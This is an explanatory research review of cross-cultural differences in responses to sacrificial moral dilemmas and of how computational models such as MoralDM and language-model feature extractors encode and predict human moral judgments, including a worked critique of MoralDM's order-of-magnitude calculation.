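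An effect of 0.49 could mean that everyone leans towards the young, or that half of the users always spare the young and the other half ignore age. The effect alone is not enough to tell how many people hold the preference. Careless answers also shrink it. If a share r of the answers are random clicks, every effect is multiplied by 1 − r, so with 20% random clicks an effect of 0.49 falls to 0.39. A country where users took less care would therefore seem to have weaker preferences about everything.

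Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, put them on a common scale, and grouped countries with similar profiles. They found three clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries together with France and some territories that were once under French leadership.

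The preferences for sparing the young and for sparing higher-status characters are both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also has a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women and for fit characters. Careless clicking cannot produce this pattern, because it would weaken all the preferences together.

These are differences in the strength of an effect, and for at least three attributes they don't reverse any country's overall preference. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026), which uses the country scores to test language models, reports that people in all 117 ranked countries prefer on balance to spare more lives, younger people and people of higher status. On its scale from 0 to 1, Japan scores 0.00 for sparing more lives and the United States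 0.68. A score of zero marks the weakest preference among the 117 countries, so people in Japan still prefer on balance to spare more lives.

Cluster averages can also hide variation between countries. The three clusters gave about the same weight to crossing legally, but this weight was greater in countries where people were richer and the rule of law was better established. A modeller who looked only at the clusters would have used the same weight for everyone.

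The users chose to visit the site, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries' populations. Awad and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the clusters resemble an independent map of cultural values. The resemblance makes it unlikely that the differences are just noise, but it is weak evidence of how large they are. Young, educated internet users in Tokyo and Chicago may be more alike than the general populations of Japan and the United States.

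### How much sacrifice people accept

Users of the main Moral Machine had to choose which group would die, so their answers can't show how much people approve of sacrifice overall. The same website had a "Classic" mode with the switch, loop and footbridge dilemmas, where users decided whether a man should act. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people, with at least 200 in each country. Everyone judged all three dilemmas in random order.

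Averaged over countries, 81% of respondents endorsed the sacrifice in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The three cases ranked in the same order in all 42 countries. The footbridge figure is far above the small minority that Cushman reports, probably in part because of the sample. Of the roughly 20,000 users who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. Awad and colleagues cite other research in which acceptance in such dilemmas had risen to 45–60% among people born after 1990, so an acceptance rate estimated from one generation may be wrong for the next, even in the same country.

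The loop case was less acceptable than the switch case everywhere, by about 9 points on average, and the gap was similar in the countries with the largest samples. This supports giving a small weight to harm used as a means, and using the same weight for every culture. But the two stories also differ in the layout of the track, and there was no version in which a heavy object rather than a person stops the trolley, so part of the gap may have another cause.

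The gap between the loop and footbridge cases varied more between countries, most clearly among those with large samples, where chance has less influence. Awad and colleagues conclude that culture strongly influences responses to the footbridge dilemma. Some of the variation in the gap may come from differences in level, since their measure of the gap (Cohen's h) only partly corrects for the distortion in the earlier example with percentages.

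People in China and Japan did endorse sacrifice much less than people in the United States, in line with earlier studies. But the United States is among the Western countries most likely to endorse it, and China and Japan are among the least likely in Asia, so comparing only these countries exaggerates the difference between East and West. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser, 2016) similarly warns that results from Russia, which shares some features of Eastern collectivism, cannot be applied directly to China or Japan.

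Awad and colleagues propose that levels of endorsement differ between countries partly because of relational mobility, the ease with which people in a society can form new relationships. People who endorse sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others, and losing a friend does more harm where friends are hard to replace. Relational mobility correlated with endorsement across the 23 countries that had a score for it (0.67 for the switch case, 0.56 for loop and 0.64 for footbridge). The correlation comes mostly from Asian countries, and the statistics imply that there were only about six. The evidence that endorsing sacrifice damages trust comes from Western societies. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it is too early to draw a clear causal link.

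In *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, Jiang and Harvey (2025) gave English and Chinese participants switch and footbridge dilemmas. Participants estimated how many people out of 100 would find each act acceptable, then rated how likely they would be to do it themselves. Both groups were less willing to push someone than to flip the switch, which replicates the shared ranking. Both also rated their own likelihood of acting lower than the approval they expected from others, and this gap was larger in the Chinese sample.

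The Chinese participants were less likely to act, particularly in the switch dilemmas. If the groups gave similar answers about the footbridge, the effect of dilemma type must be smaller in the Chinese sample, so a model that only lowers the Chinese participants' overall willingness to act would not fit the data. Jiang and Harvey conclude that the opinions participants expected from others influenced the Chinese participants more. Their design may have encouraged this influence, because participants had to think about other people's approval just before stating their own choice.

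### Personal force and harm as a means

The footbridge and loop cases differ both in personal force and in whether the agent acts on the victim. An experiment has to vary these two factors separately to find out which of them matters more in some cultures than in others.

*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated Greene and colleagues' experiments on personal force with 27,502 people in 45 countries. The planned rules excluded 80.6% of participants from the main analysis, mostly because more than half already knew such dilemmas, so a second analysis included the people who knew them. The table shows how much less acceptable participants rated the action, in points on a nine-point scale, when the agent used personal force.

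| Region | Trolley, main analysis | Speedboat, main analysis | Trolley, familiar people included | Speedboat, familiar people included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.85 | 1.18 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Southern | 1.10 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Western | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Personal force made the act less acceptable in every region and in both stories. The effect was smallest in the West in the main analysis, but with the larger sample the three regions' figures for the speedboat story are almost identical. There is good evidence that the effect has the same direction in every region, but little evidence that its size differs consistently between them. If personal force has a similar effect everywhere, the gap between the loop and footbridge cases may vary because cultures differ in how much acting on the victim matters to them. Nobody has shown this, and the two projects used different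 samples and questions, but the possibility is a good reason to repeat Waldmann and Dieterich's experiments outside Germany.

Bago and colleagues also tested whether personal force matters more when the harm is a means to an end, which is the c₃ term in the formula. They report Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it does not, and they treat values above 10 as strong evidence. In the trolley dilemmas, the Bayes factor was about 150 billion for Western participants, 9.4 for Southern participants and 0.6 for Eastern participants. Including participants who were already familiar with such dilemmas raised the Southern value to about 3 million, but the Eastern value rose only to 2.9.

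The main trolley analysis had 2,971 Western participants and 323 Eastern ones, and a Bayes factor of 0.6 hardly favours either side, so the result does not prove that the combination matters in the West and not in the East. Until someone collects a larger Eastern sample, a modeller could start with the Western weight and update it using Eastern data.

They had also predicted that personal force and intention would matter more in collectivist cultures, which stress the group over the individual. They found no strong association between collectivism and these judgments, so a country's collectivism score is a poor substitute for data from its people.

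### Accidents and intended harm

*Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (Barrett and colleagues, 2016) examines how moral judgments depend on whether the agent meant to do wrong, which is a separate question from whether the agent used harm as a means. Most people judge an accidental wrong less harshly than a deliberate one. Awad and colleagues, citing this paper and a later study by McNamara and colleagues, say that this distinction matters more in some cultures than in others and disappears in some small-scale societies.

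This is a large difference in effect, since the weight on intention can fall to about zero. Bago and colleagues instead emphasize that intention tended to affect moral judgments in small-scale societies. These statements can both be true if intention matters in most of these societies and hardly at all in a few. Either way, a model that always excuses accidents will make systematic errors in some communities, however well it predicts answers in large industrial countries.

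People may ignore the intention stated in a story because they doubt that anyone can know what another person intended, so a low weight on intention doesn't necessarily mean they think intentions are morally irrelevant. An experimenter could test this by asking participants what they believe the agent meant to do before asking for a judgment. If they disbelieve the story, the modeller should change the facts given to the model rather than the weight.

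### Which weights should vary

The level of acceptance, c₀, clearly has to be adjustable between countries. For the separate factors, the evidence supports the following:

| Factor | Direction or ranking | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Which values people protect | Ranking differs between countries | Protection reduces sensitivity to quantity by a similar amount |
| Number of lives, age and social status | Same direction in 117 countries | Differs between countries |
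| Harm as a means, without personal force | Switch above loop in 42 countries | Small and fairly uniform |
| Pushing the victim or diverting the threat | Loop above footbridge in 42 countries | Varies between countries |
| Personal force alone | Same direction in three regions | No stable regional difference |
| Personal force combined with harm as a means | Clear in the West | Unresolved in the East, and dependent on exclusions in the South |
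| Accident or intention | Accidents usually judged less harshly | Varies widely and disappears in some small-scale societies |

None of these studies compares how the agent's relationship to the victims affects moral judgment in different cultures. The Moral Machine tests for a form of omission bias, because the car can stay on course, but people's preferences about what a machine should do may not apply to a person who has to act.

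### Differences that may not be moral

Language differences could also explain differences between countries. Lim and Baron avoided translation by using English throughout, which limited them to students who read it well. At one Malaysian university, only 25% of the questionnaires came back, and Lim and Baron suspect that difficulty with English was one reason. Jiang and Harvey used English for one group and Mandarin for the other, so culture and wording changed together. In the Moral Machine data, Awad and colleagues found that the clusters remained when they included only users who relied on the pictures and never opened the written description, so translation is unlikely to have caused the clusters. Few experiments have pictures that could replace the text, but researchers could randomly assign bilingual participants to one language or the other.

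People from different cultures may also interpret the events in the same story differently. Crossing on red is normal where pedestrians routinely ignore signals, but it may seem reckless elsewhere. Awad and colleagues suggest that people in poorer countries are more tolerant of illegal crossing because they have more experience of such behaviour. A story can also remind one group of a tale that another has never heard, which Dehghani studied with Iranian and American participants. Some groups may also misunderstand the stories more often. In Bago and colleagues' full sample, 19.4% of Eastern participants met the exclusion rule for confusion, compared with 9.4% of Western participants. Including confused participants can make an effect look weaker in a culture than it is, but removing them leaves a smaller and perhaps less typical sample.

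Groups may differ in how they use response scales. Lim and Baron also asked students whether people have an obligation to try to stop each action. When students did not oppose an action themselves, Malaysians still agreed that people had this obligation 60% of the time, compared with 16% for Singaporeans and 13% for Americans. It is strange to think that people must stop something you don't object to, so some Malaysian students may have tended to agree with any statement, or may have misread the question. Comparing each person's answers to two dilemmas removes a constant tendency to answer high or low, but it does not correct for one group avoiding the ends of the scale, because that also shrinks the differences between answers.

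Finally, countries are convenient units for collecting data, but they often describe cultures poorly. In Lim and Baron's study, the three countries did not differ reliably overall, but American women gave protected answers 68% of the time and American men 42%. Within Malaysia, 36 ethnic Chinese students gave such answers 62% of the time and 11 Malay students 30%, so their combined average of about 55% describes neither group. However, the Malay sample is tiny, and ethnicity cannot be separated from religion because all the Malays were Muslim and none of the Chinese were.

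## Turning a written dilemma into input for a model

Participants usually read a dilemma as a short story, but most models need numbers or logical statements. Someone has to translate the story first, and the translation can settle a question the model is supposed to answer. In the convoy dilemma, you give an order, the trucks change direction, and 100 people in the first camp die. One coder might record that you caused 100 deaths, while another might record that you sent scarce food to the larger camp and that famine killed people in the smaller one. Both descriptions fit the text, but you break a rule against causing death only under the first.

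### Tailorability

Tailorability is the risk that modellers encode each test case in a way that makes their model succeed. In *Machine Reading as a Cognitive Science Research Instrument*, Forbus, Lockwood and colleagues (2007) define it more broadly as the possibility that results come from free parameters in the experiment more than from the hypothesis. Encoding by hand creates many such parameters. Even an honest modeller can tailor the encoding, because it is natural to look for mistakes in it and fix them after a wrong answer, but few people look as hard after a right one.

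Choosing an encoding after seeing the answers it produces can inflate a model's score. Suppose a model's yes-or-no answers are no better than coin flips, and each dilemma has two defensible encodings to which the model responds independently. At least one of the two answers will match the human majority 75% of the time, so a modeller who always keeps an encoding that produces a match would report 75% accuracy. With three encodings, the figure would be 88%.

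### Logical statements from simplified English

MoralDM's builders tried to limit how much they could tailor its input by using EA NLU (Explanation Agent Natural Language Understanding), a program that turns simplified English into logical statements. They couldn't easily shape the program around one dilemma, because several projects use it and it takes most of its concepts from ResearchCyc, a large database of everyday knowledge from the company Cycorp. They did have to extend it for this work, because earlier versions handled texts about physical processes, which have no agents with goals.

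An experimenter first rewrites the dilemma in simplified form. In the convoy story, the first sentence describes trucks taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. The second is "1000 people in a second refugee camp will die." The third presents the option to act: "You can save them by ordering the convoy to go to that refugee camp." The last states the harm that would result: "The order will cause 100 people to die in the first refugee camp."

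EA NLU parses each sentence and looks up the possible meanings of its words. "Save", for example, could mean rescuing someone, keeping something or saving a computer file. The experimenter selects the intended meaning and, where the grammar is ambiguous, the intended sentence structure. The program builds the logical statements from these selections and infers that "you" face a choice between giving the order and doing nothing, which the text never states directly. These are some of the statements in Dehghani's dissertation, with the identification numbers removed:

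| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(performedBy order you)` | You give the order |
| `(cardinality them 1000)` | There are 1,000 people in the group "them" |
| `(choices SelectingSomething Inaction)` | Doing nothing is one of the options |
| `(causes-PropSit (chosenItem SelectingSomething Inaction) die)` | Choosing to do nothing causes the deaths in the second camp |
| `(causes-PropSit (chosenItem SelectingSomething order) save)` | Choosing to give the order causes the rescue |

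This encoding treats doing nothing as a cause of deaths too. The label "Inaction" is the main thing that distinguishes allowing harm from doing it, so a model can reproduce omission bias only if it has a rule that uses this label.

The experimenter's largest influence is on the simplified text. Ritov and Baron wrote that 100 people would die "as a result", and the simplified version makes the order the explicit cause. It also omits the remark that airplanes cannot be used, which had stopped participants from imagining a way to feed both camps. For the dam dilemma, Tomai and Forbus (2009) explain in *EA NLU* that they left out several details that did not directly affect MoralDM's understanding, including that the dam would open for only a month each year. To decide what to leave out, they had to know what information the model used, so some tailorability enters before the program runs.

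Tomai and Forbus also tried to automate the choice between meanings. In four of Ritov and Baron's scenarios, the ambiguities allowed between about 63,000 and 694 million combinations of choices. Their method starts from the facts that MoralDM needs, such as the consequences of acting and of not acting, and searches for a reading of the text that makes them true. It found these facts in all four. The experimenter no longer has to choose meanings case by case, but the method favours readings that suit MoralDM, and in this test they did not compare those readings with the way participants understood the stories.

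EA NLU also could not translate 8 of the 12 scenarios from Ritov and Baron's first experiment, so Dehghani and colleagues encoded those by hand to test MoralDM on them. Those 8 scenarios therefore lack the program's protection against tailorability, and the paper reports no check by independent coders. This is a serious weakness because MoralDM sometimes decides by comparing the relations in a new case with those in stored cases, so a person who encodes two cases with the same relations makes them similar for the model.

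Coverage remains a problem. Nakos, Kuthalam and Forbus (2022) work with a later version, CNLU, which people still have to maintain by hand. They propose that the system find its own errors by asking users questions in ordinary language.

### Counts and attributes

The Moral Machine website generated its scenes from lists of characters and circumstances, so a modeller can use those lists without interpreting a text. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) represent each option as a vector, an ordered list of 24 numbers. The numbers cover 20 types of character, as well as circumstances such as crossing on a red light. If an option saves two old men, the number for old men is 2.

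Kim and colleagues next convert characters into attributes by multiplying the vector by a matrix of zeros and ones with 18 rows, one for each attribute. An old woman, for example, adds one to the count for "old" and one to the count for "female". The model can then learn a single weight for age and apply it to every elderly character.

The convoy dilemma could have a vector with three entries: people saved in the first camp, people saved in the second camp, and whether you intervene. Diverting the convoy is (0, 1000, 1) and letting it continue is (100, 0, 0). A small matrix can add the two camps together:

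A = [1 1 0; 0 0 1]

A(0, 1000, 1) = (1000, 1)

A(100, 0, 0) = (100, 0)

A model with weights for these two attributes can favour saving more lives and still penalise intervention. However, it cannot represent the first camp's prior claim to food already on its way, because the matrix has merged the camps. Adding the row [1 0 0] would restore the distinction. The choice of attributes makes this method tailorable, and a modeller who adds rows until the predictions fit may learn little about new dilemmas.

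A vector also discards relations. It can record that you intervene and that 100 people die, but not that your intervention leads to their deaths or how. If a group contains a child and an adult and one of them is crossing illegally, separate counts for "child", "adult" and "crossing illegally" don't show which of them is doing so. A modeller can add an entry for each important combination, but has to think of it in advance. The switch and footbridge dilemmas would have identical vectors if the entries covered only deaths and intervention. Entries for personal force and harm as a means would separate them, but someone would have to interpret the stories to fill them in.

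### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram keeps the connections between events. It shows what an act brings about, step by step, and marks the outcome that the agent intends. For the order to divert the convoy, it might look like this:

```
order → convoy changes course → food reaches second camp → 1,000 survive (goal)
order → convoy changes course → first camp gets no food → 100 die
```

A second diagram would show what happens without the order. A program can use these diagrams to tell a means from a side effect. The 100 deaths are not on the path to the goal, so they are a side effect.

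The coder still decides how many steps to include. EA NLU's statements connect the order directly to the 100 deaths and omit the lack of food in between. Including that step could change a prediction, since MoralDM has separate rules for direct and indirect causation. The coder must also supply the goal if the story gives no motive, as in the convoy dilemma. The diagram leaves out each event's likelihood and the agent's relationship to the victims unless the coder adds them.

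Intentions are especially easy to mix with moral judgments. Dehghani encoded an Iranian tale about a champion wrestler who loses a match on purpose so that his poorer opponent can buy a house. The encoding includes a rule that gives this choice high moral value if the wrestler intends to make his opponent's mother happy, although that judgment appears nowhere in the simplified text. Such a rule may be reasonable in a traditional story that the model uses as an example, but in a test case it would give the model part of the answer.

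### Features extracted by a language model

A language model can read the original story and answer questions about it, and a separate formula can then use the answers to predict the moral judgment. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4 on 148 scenarios about breaking rules. In one group of scenarios, children jump into a swimming pool in a way that the rules forbid because the splashing could ruin artwork in a nearby tent. GPT-4 answered questions such as whether the children in the tent would be distracted, and the researchers converted its answers into numbers from 1 ("definitely no") to 4 ("definitely yes").

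With features and formulas from earlier psychology research, the predictions were 84.1% accurate when GPT-4 supplied the feature values and 88.1% accurate when people did, a difference of only five or six scenarios. When GPT-4 also chose the features, accuracy was 83.3%, and many of its choices overlapped with the psychologists'. GPT-4 was about as accurate when it judged the scenarios directly (84.3%), but its estimates of the share of people who would find an act acceptable were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.10 or 0.11 for the three combined methods.

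These scores measure how useful GPT-4's coding is for prediction, not how closely it agrees with human coders. When Kwon and colleagues compared the values themselves, they found that GPT-4 could be too accurate. People often overestimated the cost of repairing damaged property, while GPT-4's estimates were close to the true cost. In another experiment, a fish population would collapse if too many people used a powerful new hook. GPT-4's outcomes matched the experimenters' calculations, but people became pessimistic before the number of users reached that threshold. Predictions based on GPT-4's values correlated with human judgments at 0.92, and those based on people's values at 0.96. A model of human judgment therefore needs participants' beliefs about the story as input, even when those beliefs are mistaken.

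For the convoy, a builder could ask the language model how many people die under each option, whether the order causes the 100 deaths, and whether the rescue depends on those deaths. The likely answers are 100, 1,000, yes and no. These answers form another vector, so the method discards anything the builder didn't ask about. The cause of the deaths is also disputed, and a bare "yes" doesn't show how the model reached that answer.

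More recent systems automate other parts of the encoding. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) present COMETH, a system that reduces each of 300 short scenarios to its main action and groups similar actions. They scored how well these groups matched the six types of action they had used to write the scenarios, with 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. With the instruction that worked best on average, three language models scored 0.75, 0.79 and 0.87. Asking for only one word lowered the scores, probably because it could reduce "performs euthanasia" to "administer". The researchers had written 50 variants of each action, so stories from other sources would probably be harder to group.

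COMETH then sorts the scenarios by how people judged them, and a language model looks for features that distinguish the resulting groups. In one example, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn at night. The encoding marks "Armed attacker" as present, although the story doesn't mention the stranger attacking or carrying a weapon. About 59% of participants supported the farmer. Some may have imagined a threat, but the feature makes their support easier to predict by adding a fact to the story. Morlat and colleagues derive the features from groups based on human judgments, so a fair test requires scenarios that weren't used to choose the features.

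Language models can also write logical statements, which avoids EA NLU's restricted grammar. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), Gemma-4 31B turns dilemmas into constraints that a logic program can check. Its instructions are to use true-or-false variables and, where possible, two duties that contradict each other. Such an encoding could easily omit the convoy's figures of 1,000 and 100, and the instruction to find a contradiction may hide a compromise that the story allows.

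### Checks that a builder can run

A builder should write down the coding rules and finish the encoding before seeing the human answers. Builders often already know the answers to published dilemmas. MoralDM's builders, for example, chose scenarios in which they knew that people departed from the utilitarian prediction. They could still have given the coding to people who knew neither the results nor the model's rules. A language model's training data may include the published results, so it needs new stories for this check.

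At least two people should code the stories independently. Simple agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders decide whether the harm is a means in 20 dilemmas. Each answers "yes" four times, and they agree on 18 cases. Observed agreement is 0.90, but chance alone would produce 0.68, so κ is about 0.69. Each feature needs its own score because a combined score can hide disagreement about intentions when agreement on the number of deaths is near-perfect. Two sets of logical statements may use different names for the same facts, so it is better to compare the answers each set yields to a fixed list of questions. If a disagreement remains, the builder can run the model with both encodings and report both results.

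Coders, human or machine, also need a way to record that the story doesn't contain an answer. Kwon and colleagues let GPT-4 reply "n/a", then replaced the missing value with the average for that feature. This keeps the formula working but treats an unknown fact as if it had the average value. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) proposes testing whether language models recognise missing information, as well as how they identify and weigh morally relevant features.

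Finally, paraphrases of a story should yield the same encoding. The convoy story could end with "the order will cause 100 people to die" or with "without this food, 100 people will die". If only the first version produces a causal link between the order and the deaths, the encoder is responding to the word "cause". With EA NLU, a different person should simplify each paraphrase, since one person might turn both into the same sentences. The builder should also change a morally relevant fact, such as whether the rescue depends on the victim's death, and check that the encoding changes, because an encoder that gives every story the same description would pass the paraphrase test. Paraphrases can also test a finished model, but checking the encoding separately shows whether a changed answer comes from the translation or from the model's reasoning.

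## Building a model from rules and remembered cases

Once a dilemma is in logical form, MoralDM uses two methods together to reach a decision. It applies hand-written rules about outcomes and sacred values, and it looks for similar dilemmas it has already solved and copies their answer. Dehghani and colleagues combined the two because their rules don't cover every situation, and the program can't copy an answer until it has solved dilemmas in memory.

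For each dilemma, the program works through these steps:

1. Add up the utilities of each option's consequences.
2. Check for a sacred value, and use the result to set a parameter, k, that controls how coarsely the program compares the utilities.
3. Classify the two utilities as close, greater or distant.
4. Choose an option with a utilitarian or a deontological rule.
5. Compare the dilemma with every solved one in memory, and copy the decision from those that match.
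6. Settle any disagreement between the rules and the remembered cases.

### Utilities, sacred values and rules

MoralDM calculates an option's utility by subtracting the number of people who die from the number who survive. Diverting the convoy saves 1,000 people and kills 100, so its utility is 900. Doing nothing has a utility of −900, because 1,000 people die and 100 survive. The utilitarian baseline counted only deaths, so it gave these options −100 and −1,000. Counting survivors as well doubles the gap, but diverting the convoy still has the higher utility.

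The program finds sacred values by checking the consequences against a list. Dehghani's dissertation gives ten entries, each pairing a kind of victim with an event, such as a person with dying, fish with extinction, a forest with deforestation, or factory workers with layoffs. Several closely match scenarios from Ritov and Baron's experiments, so the list, like the encoding of the stories, leaves room for tailoring the model to the results it is meant to explain.

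The program applies the deontological rule only when the dilemma involves a sacred value and the utilities are not distant, meaning they don't differ by an order of magnitude. In all other cases, it chooses the option with the highest utility.

Dehghani and colleagues describe the deontological rule as choosing the option that does not violate a sacred value, but the version in the dissertation's appendix selects the option labelled "Inaction" if that option also involves a sacred value. People die under both options in the convoy dilemma, so the program selects not diverting the convoy solely because of the label. It does not infer that diverting the convoy would break a rule against killing. It would give the wrong answer for people who treat a sacred value as a duty to act, as many of Tanner and Medin's participants did.

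### Comparing quantities coarsely

To represent quantity insensitivity, the program must treat some unequal numbers as roughly equal. In *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making*, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues use order-of-magnitude reasoning, a method from engineering that helps when exact figures are missing. They explain it with Olivier Raiman's image of a balance that can weigh with more or less precision, so that 900 and 1,000 weigh the same if the balance is coarse enough.

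They start from a system by Philippe Dague that has four relations between numbers and two adjustable parameters, and simplify it to three relations and one parameter, k, between 0 and 1:

- A and B are close if |A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|).
- B is greater than A if |A| ≤ k × |B|.
- A and B are distant if |A − B| > k × max(|A|, |B|).

For example, 90 and 100 differ by 10, so the program treats them as close at k = 0.2, which allows a difference of up to 20, but as distant at k = 0.05, which allows only 5. A higher k makes the comparison coarser. Any two numbers are either close or distant, and "greater" can apply in either case.

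The program sets k in two stages. It begins with k = 1 − |a/b|, where a and b are the two utilities. Then it works out a modifier, ε:

ε = k / (1 − k) if k < ½

ε = (1 − k) / k if k ≥ ½

If the dilemma involves a sacred value, the program adds ε to k, which makes the comparison coarser. Otherwise, it subtracts ε.

### The convoy calculation

For the convoy dilemma, Dehghani and colleagues report that k starts at 0 and ε is 1. The sacred value raises k to 1, so the utilities count as close and the program chooses inaction. Without a sacred value, they say, k would have stayed at 0 and the utilities would have counted as distant.

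The starting value is correct, since 1 − |900/−900| = 0. But the formula for ε then gives 0/(1 − 0) = 0, not 1, so adding it leaves k at 0. Setting k to 1 anyway does not help:

|900 − (−900)| = 1,800

1 × max(900, 900) = 900

The difference is larger than the program allows, so the utilities are distant, and the program should choose the higher one and divert the convoy. That is the opposite of the reported result. A positive and a negative utility can never be close under this definition, because the difference between them is always larger than either number and k cannot exceed 1. Ignoring the signs doesn't fix the calculation either. The program would then compare 900 with 900, which are close even at k = 0, so the sacred value would make no difference.

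Other dilemmas have the same problem. Because MoralDM counts each group under both options, the two utilities are always equal in size and opposite in sign, and k always starts at 0. In another of Ritov and Baron's scenarios, money for preventing traffic accidents can save 50 lives in one area or 200 in another. The utilities are −150 and 150, which gives the same k as in the convoy dilemma.

The program itself may have calculated something else. The rules in Dehghani's appendix set k by comparing the harm and the benefit of a single option, which for diverting the convoy are 100 deaths and 1,000 rescues. If the program ignores the minus sign on the deaths, the formulas give

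k = 1 − 100/1,000 = 0.9

ε = (1 − 0.9)/0.9 ≈ 0.11

With a sacred value, k rises to about 1.01 and the program allows a difference of about 1,011. The actual difference is 900, so the numbers count as close. Without a sacred value, k falls to about 0.79 and the program allows a difference of 789, so the numbers count as distant. This matches the reported result, although 1.01 is slightly outside the permitted range for k.

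However, almost any other numbers would give the same result. The starting k is exactly the difference between the two numbers as a share of the larger one, so every pair starts on the border between close and distant. Any increase in k makes the pair close, and any decrease makes it distant. If diverting the convoy killed one person and saved a million, the program would still decide against it. Unless some other adjustment lowers k, the rule that lets a huge benefit outweigh a sacred value never applies. The program would then ignore quantity whenever a sacred value is present, even though k was meant to represent degrees of sensitivity to it.

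### A version that works

The idea that a sacred value makes the comparison coarser does not depend on these formulas. The simplest repair is to stop calculating k from the numbers and set it in advance, for example at 0.95 when there is a sacred value and 0.5 when there isn't. With 100 deaths and 1,000 rescues, the difference is 900. That is below 950 (0.95 × 1,000), so with a sacred value the program treats the numbers as close and does not divert the convoy. It is above 500 (0.5 × 1,000), so without a sacred value the program diverts it. If diverting killed only 40 people, the difference would be 960, and the program would divert the convoy even with a sacred value.

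With k at 0.95, the program refuses unless the harm is less than 5% of the benefit. The earlier choice formula instead weighs the penalty c against the difference between the two. Someone with a penalty of 950 will probably leave the original convoy alone, since diverting it saves 900 more people than it kills. If both numbers were ten times larger, the difference would be 9,000 and they would probably divert it. The program would refuse in both cases because the harm is still 10% of the benefit. An experimenter could therefore tell the two models apart by multiplying all the numbers in a dilemma by ten.

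### Which way causal structure moves k

MoralDM also adjusts k according to what the agent acts on and whether the harm is direct. Waldmann and Dieterich's students were more willing to sacrifice a few people when the agent acted on the threat than on the victim. Acting on the threat should therefore make the program more sensitive to quantity, with a lower k. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, in *MoralDM*, a third 2008 paper about the program, report the finding the other way round, and the published settings also disagree:

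| Account | Reading of Waldmann and Dieterich: people attend more to totals when they act on | Sensitivity when acting on the threat | Sensitivity when harm is indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehghani and colleagues, *An Integrated Reasoning Approach* | The threat | Low | Higher |
| Dehghani and colleagues, *Order of Magnitude Reasoning* | The victim | Low | Lower |
| Dehghani and colleagues, *MoralDM* | The victim | Low | Lower |
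| Dehghani, main text | The threat, judging by the settings | High | Lower |

Only the dissertation adjusts for threats in the direction that the experiments support. Its appendix disagrees with its main text about indirect harm, since the appendix's rule for double effect makes the program more sensitive when the harm to a sacred value is indirect. These differences don't affect the convoy result, because Dehghani and colleagues treat its two options as having the same causal structure. But anyone who rebuilds MoralDM will have to choose a direction, and should choose the one that the experiments support.

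### Copying a decision from a similar case

To compare dilemmas, MoralDM uses the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program based on the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of analogy. SME compares cases by aligning their relations, such as who causes what, more than their surface details. Dehghani uses a factory dilemma as the closest match to the convoy dilemma, though a famine and a factory closure have little in common on the surface. In the factory dilemma, an office funds a plant with 50 workers. They would lose their jobs if the office withdrew the money, which could instead save another plant with 500 workers.

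The plant's 50 workers correspond to the 100 people in the first camp, the 500 workers to the 1,000 people in the second, and withdrawing support to ordering the convoy to turn. SME gives each of these correspondences a score. When two relations match, it passes some of their score down to the things they connect, so a mapping that preserves a chain of causes scores higher than one with only isolated matches.

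SME then looks for statements in the solved case that have no counterpart in the new one but are connected to parts that do. The stored decision is one such statement. In the factory dilemma the program chose to do nothing, so SME suggests doing nothing about the convoy. Such a suggestion is called a candidate inference.

MoralDM accepts the suggestion only if the two dilemmas are similar enough and have the same order-of-magnitude relation between their utilities. The dissertation adds that if the agent's intention in the stored case has moral value, the inferred intention in the new case must have it too. The program then counts the accepted suggestions and picks the option with the most support. It breaks ties by choosing the option whose supporting cases are more similar on average.

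Dehghani set the similarity threshold at 0.45, which worked best among the values from 0.35 to 0.60 that he tested on four dilemmas drawn at random from his test set. The next value he tried, 0.50, would have rejected the match between the factory and convoy dilemmas, which have a similarity of 0.474. Because he also used those four dilemmas to evaluate the program, analogy may do less well on new ones.

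If only one of the two methods reaches an answer, MoralDM uses it. When they disagree, the 2008 versions follow the rules, so remembered cases matter only when the rules give no answer. The 2009 version follows the remembered case if it closely resembles the new one, and otherwise follows the rules. Under this version, two people with the same rules could decide differently because they remember different cases.

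### Results on published dilemmas

Dehghani and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of participants in the original study. They first tested MoralDM on eight dilemmas, four from Ritov and Baron and four from Waldmann and Dieterich. The full model and the rules alone both got all eight right, while analogy alone got five. Analogy failed on the first dilemma because no cases were stored yet, and on two others, including Waldmann and Dieterich's torpedo story, because no stored case had a similar enough causal structure.

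Dehghani and colleagues describe Waldmann and Dieterich's participants as choosing between the two versions of each story, such as throwing a bomb onto the patio or throwing a guest onto the bomb, but in the original experiment each student saw only one version. Both actions cause the same number of deaths, so a choice between them tests whether a program chooses to act on the threat rather than on a person. It can't show when people will refuse to act at all.

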